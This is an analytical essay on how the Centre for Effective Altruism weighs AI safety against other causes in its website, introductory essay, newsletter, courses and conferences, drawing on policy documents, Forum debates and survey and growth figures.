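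In setting this split, CEA first favoured existential risk because it is a harder subject, which needs more space, and because the people most heavily involved in EA would, on average, give it more than half of the movement's future resources. CEA then reduced that share slightly, because readers who saw 80% of the content on one area might reasonably conclude that they were meant to choose it. Even if everything under "other causes" were longtermist, the total would be 65%, below Dalton's 70–80%.

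Conferences have a different balance, and Robinson's figures for 2023 leaned further towards existential risk than CEA's for 2022. The last four columns below divide up only the content about particular causes:

| Content | Principles or cross-cause | Existential risk | Global health and development | Animal welfare | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory material, 2022 policy | about 33% | 50% | 20% | 15% | 15% |
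| EA Global and the locally organised EAGx conferences, 2022 | 54% | 50% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| EA Global, three main stages, 2023 | 33% | 64% | 21% | 15% | none given |

The two conference rows aren't strictly comparable, because the 2023 figures leave out EAGx and the smaller sessions.

In *CEA's Approach to Moderation and Content Curation* (2023), Dalton thought the policy still broadly described CEA's practice. Dalton was unsure whether the subject had been handled well, and left future leaders free to change the policy. They have mostly kept it. In 2024, Robinson agreed with most of it and wrote that "EA is not AI safety", but expected AI safety to keep getting more attention than any other cause. Robinson sometimes worried that this could go too far.

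Robinson also openly explained the reasons. CEA's staff tended to favour existential risk, and most of its money came from an Open Philanthropy team concerned mainly with risks from emerging technologies. The funding weakens the defence that curators simply feature what they judge most important, because CEA also has to show that team progress on the measures the team cares about.

In March 2025, Zach Robinson and CEA's chief of staff, Oscar, set out a two-year strategy in *Stewardship*. They chose a principles-first approach "rather than becoming an AI org", and wrote that CEA exists to serve the world and not the EA community. *Building sustainable momentum* (Zach and Oscar, 2026) describes that approach as the first major strategic decision of Robinson's tenure and reports on a second year of plans built on it. Neither document contains new percentages, and the 2022 policy was still on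 CEA's website in July 2026.

### Surveys, experts and the order of articles

If the site should reflect the community, the right amount of AI content depends on who counts as a member. The reader who counted the Handbook's pages used the EA Survey, in which 16% of respondents had named AI as their top cause. Among respondents who worked full-time for non-profits, the figure was 11%, against 44% for poverty. Another commenter counted the staff of organisations that sent updates to the EA Newsletter and found that about 66% worked at groups focused on the far future, 22% at groups focused on poverty and 12% at groups focused on animals. Most of the far-future staff probably worked on AI, so by this measure giving AI 45% of the Handbook's pages was roughly right.

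Other readers quickly pointed out that this headcount was biased. Someone who works on poverty in order to do the most good may well be at an aid charity or in a government department, and those employers have no reason to send news to the EA Newsletter. The commenter who made the count did not think it should decide how to divide up the Handbook either.

Dalton hoped to avoid the problem by surveying everyone who had spent more than a year thinking carefully about which causes matter most. Attempts to commission the survey failed, and critics doubted it would help. One noted that philosophers of religion are more likely than other philosophers to believe in God, but that this is hardly evidence that God exists. Another observed that some research institutes would hire only people with a certain worldview, so polling more of their staff was like reading several copies of the same newspaper.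 Robinson saw a similar feedback loop in CEA's meetings, where a survey of the guests could justify more emphasis on existential risk, and therefore more guests who worked on it.

Robinson still rejected community surveys as the standard, because members have not all thought equally hard about causes and often change their minds. In the 2019 survey, 42% had favoured a different cause when they joined. Surveys of members are also circular, like surveys of experts, so neither method has a neutral starting point. If years of longtermist material discouraged people who cared most about poverty, those people are no longer there to answer, as the critic of the third Handbook admitted.

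Both sides assumed that readers notice the balance between causes, and the dispute matters much less if they don't. The critic objected that AI came above animals on the homepage, and CEA feared that too much content on one cause would look like an instruction. Neither had much evidence. Gertler had led two introductory discussion groups whose members spent the first three weeks talking almost entirely about near-term causes, and took this as a sign that newcomers would see EA as broad. The critic asked for a more rigorous study. In March 2021, a commenter proposed experiments with content on effectivealtruism.org, which might have supplied some of the evidence both sides lacked.

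## The introductory essay since 2022 and the newcomer's path through the site

In August 2022 CEA finished a new introductory essay for the site, *What is effective altruism?* Several people worked on drafts over some months, and Benjamin Todd wrote the final version. CEA still uses the essay, revised and retitled *Effective altruism in depth*. It takes about 12 minutes to read, and visitors who want to know why EA cares about AI will probably start there.

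### Accuracy before inspiration

In *Announcing a new introduction to effective altruism*, CEA said it wanted the essay to be accurate more than inspiring. The essay was mainly for people who had already heard of EA and were looking it up on Google, though CEA also hoped to reach journalists and professors. So it opens with a plain definition, then gives five examples of EA work, four values and some answers to common objections. CEA left striking stories to writers such as Peter Singer and Nate Soares, whose pieces appeal strongly to a narrower group.

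The essay's order annoyed some people. A national EA group paid somebody who knew little about EA to translate it. The translator read through the long examples, reached the sentence saying that these projects don't define EA, and asked what the point of reading them had been. They also found the old introduction more engaging. This was only one reader, but CEA had asked for feedback from this sort of person. Another commenter defended the order, saying that most outsiders want to know what EA does.

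The five examples are, in order, preventing pandemics, providing basic medical supplies in poor countries, AI alignment research, ending factory farming, and improving decision-making. AI is one of the five, a much smaller share than it had in the 2018 Handbook.

### The essay's argument about AI

Todd begins by admitting that people in EA often choose issues that seem "counterintuitive, obscure or exaggerated". An extra person can usually do more on a problem that others neglect, and neglected problems are nearly always unconventional ones. This explains why a good cause might look odd, but it gives no reason to think that an odd-looking cause is good. For that, Todd offers an argument in roughly six steps:

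1. AI is progressing rapidly, and the best systems do things that no system could do ten years earlier.
2. The leading labs want to build AI that is at least as good as people at every task. Various arguments and expert surveys suggest that somebody will more likely than not succeed this century.
3. According to standard economic models, human-level AI could make technological progress much faster. The result might matter as much as the Industrial Revolution, or more.
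4. If people handle this well, everyone could prosper. If they handle it badly, a tiny elite could gain extreme power. In the worst case people could lose control of the AI systems, and have as little say over their future as chimpanzees have over theirs.
5. The outcome would affect all future generations as well as the present one.
6. Very few people work on AI alignment, so the problem is neglected.

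The far future comes in only at the fifth step of the argument, as a reason for extra urgency, whereas Whittlestone's 2017 page started from it. A reader who doesn't care about people a million years from now can reject that step and still accept the rest, which makes this a better argument for a general reader.

Its weakest point is step four, where Todd warns that people might be unable to govern AI more capable than themselves but doesn't explain why such systems would pursue anything people don't want. Shah had spent much of a conference talk on that question. Todd concedes that a few paragraphs can't do the case justice, and links to three longer introductions. He also doesn't estimate how likely a catastrophe is, so readers can't compare AI with the essay's malaria nets, which save a child's life for about $5,500.

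The remedy also addresses only half of the danger. Solving alignment would not prevent an elite with perfectly obedient AI systems from holding extreme power, and might even make that outcome easier to bring about. Yet all the work Todd lists is about alignment: Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a research centre at Berkeley, alignment teams inside the labs, and the technical agenda *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The governance ideas from Dafoe's and O'Keefe's talks are missing, and CEA had not added them by November 2026.

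### What CEA had changed by November 2026

CEA kept the five examples in the same order and left the argument about AI nearly word for word as it was, including the chimpanzees. It mostly updated the facts:

| | 2022 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | "limited" | "meaningful" |
| Mathematics | college-level problems | Olympiad-level problems |
| Humour | explains jokes | tells jokes |
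| Generated media | realistic images | realistic videos |
| Coding | basic | advanced |
| Human-level AI | more likely than not this century | the same, with many forecasting it "within a decade" |
| Labs with alignment teams | DeepMind, OpenAI | DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Alignment researchers | a couple of hundred | a few thousand |
| People making AI more powerful | tens of thousands | hundreds of thousands, potentially millions |

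The most important addition is "within a decade". A student choosing a career could read "this century" as a concern for their grandchildren, but ten years after 2026 they will still be early in their working life. Dewey had put the chance of transformative AI by that year, 2036, at more than 10%.

The list of abilities was already out of date when CEA's revised text was online in November 2026. It includes Olympiad problems, which people have already solved, whereas *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), by the mathematician Terence Tao, discusses a counterexample, found with an AI model, to a conjecture that had been open for decades. "Advanced coding" is also an understatement. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), by the programmer Jarred Sumner, describes how one engineer supervised Anthropic's model Claude while it moved about 535,000 lines of code into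 another programming language in 11 days. A reader who knows only the essay would underestimate how far step one has gone.

The revised text is also somewhat inconsistent about how well known AI risk is. CEA added a sentence crediting *Superintelligence* with preparing the way for the books, reporting and documentaries that have brought catastrophic AI risk "to global attention", but a few paragraphs earlier the essay still uses AI alignment as its example of an issue that might seem obscure.

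CEA replaced the four values too. The 2022 list was prioritisation, impartial altruism, open truthseeking and collaborative spirit. The new one is:

- *scope sensitivity*, which means recognising that some actions do far more good than others;
- *impartiality*, or not favouring people merely because they are near us or like us;
- *scout mindset*, which is trying to see the world accurately and being willing to change one's mind;
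- *recognition of tradeoffs*, since time or money spent on one thing can't go to another.

Most of this is relabelling, but CEA did not announce the change, and a critic on the Forum noticed it in November 2025. The critic pointed out that CEA had chosen an earlier set of principles in 2017 through a more deliberate process and had invited other organisations to endorse them. A CEA designer explained that the new list matched the principles behind Robinson's principles-first strategy. The designer had also dropped the passage about collaboration by mistake and restored it, though no longer as one of the four principles. The critic thought the new wording had too much jargon, while another commenter was glad to lose "truthseeking", a word that Forum users mostly used when accusing each other of lacking it.

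### Is alignment still neglected?

The two versions of the essay give only rough numbers of researchers, so the ratio between them depends on what one takes "tens of thousands" or "a few thousand" to mean. With some plausible readings, it comes out like this:

| | Working on alignment | Making AI more powerful | Second group per alignment researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, low | 200 | 20,000 | 100 |
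| 2022, high | 200 | 90,000 | 450 |
| 2026, low | 3,000 | 200,000 | about 67 |
| 2026, high | 3,000 | 2,000,000 | about 667 |

On these readings, the number of alignment researchers grew fifteenfold in four years, while the ratio hardly moved. The 2026 range contains the 2022 range, so the figures don't show whether the balance got slightly better or worse. Some of the growth may not be real if CEA counted more kinds of job in 2026 than Todd did in 2022.

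The ratio isn't obviously the right measure of neglectedness. Effective altruists care about neglectedness because of diminishing returns, which depend mainly on how many people already work on a problem. If each doubling of the field achieves the same amount, an extra researcher's contribution is inversely proportional to the size of the field, and the 3,001st person adds about a fifteenth of what the 201st did. By that standard, alignment is far less neglected than it was in 2022, and the difference is even larger compared with 2018, when Garfinkel put the field at under about a hundred people.

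The ratio makes more sense if alignment research has to keep pace with AI capabilities. Each more capable system may bring new safety problems, so a field that grows only as fast as the rest of AI would never catch up. A problem can also become more urgent while more people work on it, and "within a decade" suggests that this one has. But the essay gives the ratio without this reasoning, so a reader could easily conclude that the case for joining the field hasn't changed since 2022.

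### From a search result to a job

Someone who looks up effective altruism and clicks on the site arrives at its homepage, *Find the best ways to help others*. In May 2025 the homepage placed "Existential risk and the long-term future" alongside global health, animal welfare and other areas, and linked to the essay several times. The essay ends by suggesting that readers join a course, subscribe to the newsletter or come to a conference, and CEA repeats these suggestions on the *Resources* page.

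The newsletter asks least of a newcomer. It is a monthly email with summaries of articles, news, jobs and events. On *The Effective Altruism Newsletter*, its sign-up page, CEA claims more than 60,000 subscribers and offers each new one a free book from a list of six. Three of the six are by Singer and deal with poverty or animals, and one, Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, is about existential risk. The newsletter's writer explained in 2025 that it had moved away from news about EA itself and towards things that people in EA find important, and gave an article on why AGI might come soon as an example. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly what the essay calls human-level AI.)

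The course is a bigger commitment, with about three and a half hours a week of readings and small-group discussion for eight weeks. It is free. *Intro to Effective Altruism*, a course listing, advertises a community of more than 3,000 learners from over 50 countries. CEA runs the course several times a year, with one round from July to August 2026 and another starting on 7 December. Graduates can go on to an in-depth programme, which CEA also offers on *Courses on effective altruism*.

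AI has had a modest place in the course. In the 2021 curriculum, as Gertler outlined it, AI shared one of the eight parts with biological risks. Longtermism and existential risk in general each had their own part, so up to three of the eight related to AI. In the June 2025 round, described on the page *Learn the core ideas of Effective Altruism*, the first three weeks covered careful thinking about how to help, differences in impact (with global poverty as the example), and concern for animals. Any week on AI therefore came fourth at the earliest, after students had applied the general ideas to other causes.

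Conferences and careers come last, and many visitors seem to go straight to careers. In 2025 CEA moved its Opportunities Board, a list of jobs and similar openings, to effectivealtruism.org. According to *Moving on from the EA Forum* (2026), by the departing head of CEA's Online Team, the board is regularly the site's most viewed page.

Newcomers may also see more about AI the further they follow the path. For career advice, the essay recommends 80,000 Hours first and Probably Good second. 80,000 Hours has since made the safe transition to AGI its main focus, so a reader who learned from the essay that no single cause defines EA may click through to an organisation focused mostly on AI. One of its staff expected it to keep its older articles online and keep linking to EA, but guessed that it would bring in somewhat fewer people than if it had kept its broader focus. A Forum commenter was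 more worried, and imagined people who would suit an animal charity looking at 80,000 Hours, deciding that "EA is just an AI thing now" and leaving.

### The 2025 redesign

The essay was for readers who wanted to understand EA. When CEA redesigned the site around the essay in 2025, CEA also wanted readers to think well of EA and act on it. The designer in charge named three audiences: people who might take up high-impact careers, large and small donors, and "opinion shapers and people in power", such as journalists and policymakers.

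CEA chose some of the wording using tests by the research group Rethink Priorities. Several taglines were tested, and "Find the best ways to help others" went on the homepage. "Doing good better", the title of MacAskill's best-known book on EA, did worst. People also responded better to "philosophy" and "movement" than to "research field" and "practical community". The designer replaced a graph of economic growth with a short video, simplified menus that test users had got lost in, and gathered the next steps on a new "Take action" page.

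Visitors spend an average of about a minute on the homepage, so the designer made it easy to skim. A minute is long enough to mention existential risk, but the argument about AI comes in the middle of a 12-minute essay, so visitors who only skim the homepage never reach it.

The early results were encouraging but vague. Visitors used the "Take action" page often, mostly to follow links about donations and careers, and more visitors than before went on to the Forum, EA Global and the common questions. The designer planned to test different versions of a page on different visitors, much as a commenter had urged in 2021.

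Some Forum readers called the new site warmer and more human. One reader mildly preferred the old site because the new one felt as though "someone is trying to sell something to me". This reader disliked the row of logos from the BBC, *The New York Times* and others, which seemed meant to make visitors trust EA because famous institutions had written about it, though not always favorably. On a scale from 1 (Wikipedia) to 10 (the Adidas website), the reader gave the new site about 5.5 and would have preferred 3.5. The complaint has some force, since CEA had put accuracy before inspiration in 2022 and was now also choosing words by how people responded to them. But the site still had the long essay for people who preferred explicit arguments, and a clear menu helps them too.

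### Evidence that the site influences people

There is good evidence that people use the site. Gertler's figures for one week in March 2021 had shown visitors opening the introductory pages far more often than the articles on the homepage list. Li, McCurdy and colleagues (2026), in *CEA is growing again*, give annual totals for each stage of the path:

| Number of people | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
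| Visitors to effectivealtruism.org who viewed at least three pages | 31,000 | 40,208 | 30% |
| Newsletter subscribers who clicked on at least one link | 12,354 | 14,535 | 18% |
| Graduates of CEA's online courses | 561 | 769 | 37% |
| Opportunities Board visitors who clicked on at least three openings | 504 | 1,273 | 153% |
| People who attended EA Global | 2,294 | 2,943 | 28% |

These rows don't track one group of people from a first visit to a conference. Somebody can attend EA Global without ever opening the site, and most of the 40,208 visitors did not take the course. Three page views is also a low threshold, since a person could reach it while looking for the right page.

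The newsletter was about to reach 64,000 subscribers in early 2026, but many of them never open it, as Li explained in the comments under *CEA is growing again*. Fewer than a quarter of that number clicked on anything in 2025. The share of the site's visitors who subscribed rose from 0.6% to 2.6%, though CEA had also made subscribing easier. From 1 April 2025, new subscribers no longer had to confirm by email, and in the first weeks after that they opened the introductory emails only about half as often as earlier subscribers had.

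CEA also spent more to get some of this growth. Li and colleagues estimate that the cost of reaching people at the earliest stage rose by 24% to 59%, while the number of people at that stage rose by 25%. Much of the extra money went on EA's public image, and Zach and Oscar admit that CEA's efforts outside the community "have not yet translated into impactful outcomes".

It is much harder to establish whether the site changes what people do with their lives. The EA Survey asks respondents where they first heard of EA. The three most common answers in 2024 were a personal contact (17.9%), 80,000 Hours (15.8%) and something they had read, such as a book or a blog post (12.7%). The same three led in *EA Survey 2022*, at 22.6%, 13.5% and 13.1%. The figure for 80,000 Hours is probably somewhat too high, because it also sent many people to the survey. Without them, its 2024 share falls to 11.5%.

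Effectivealtruism.org is not among the leading answers, but this is weak evidence that it has little influence. Anyone who searches for "effective altruism" has already heard the phrase elsewhere, so the site could persuade thousands of people without being the first source for any of them. The survey's researchers also sorted 1,196 written answers by whether EA outreach had played a part. In 24% of them, people had come across something made by members of EA that nobody had promoted to them. A website found through a search would belong in that group, but so would many books and everything on 80,000 Hours.

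A more useful survey question is what helped people to get involved, for which respondents can choose several answers. In 2024, 59.2% chose 80,000 Hours, 45% chose personal contacts and 34.2% chose GiveWell. Among highly engaged respondents, 9.4% chose CEA's online programmes, which include the introductory course, compared with 4.5% of the less engaged. These answers still depend on people's judgement of their own past, and the survey reaches only those who stayed interested enough to answer it, so it misses anyone who read the essay, disliked the part about AI and left.

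CEA's own career figures have the opposite problem, because they include people whom CEA may not have influenced. In 2025, about 2,700 people had a job that CEA considered high-impact and had used one of its programmes in the previous three years, up from about 2,250. Li and colleagues call this a proxy, not a causal analysis, since many other organisations help people change careers. About 30% of the growth came from professionals who already had such jobs when they first encountered CEA. CEA also can't trace any of the 2,700 back to the essay, because it doesn't systematically record who visits the website. Rory Fenton joined CEA in January 2026 to build up its evaluation work. The next month he called measuring CEA's effect on careers and donations a top priority, and was still "in learning mode".
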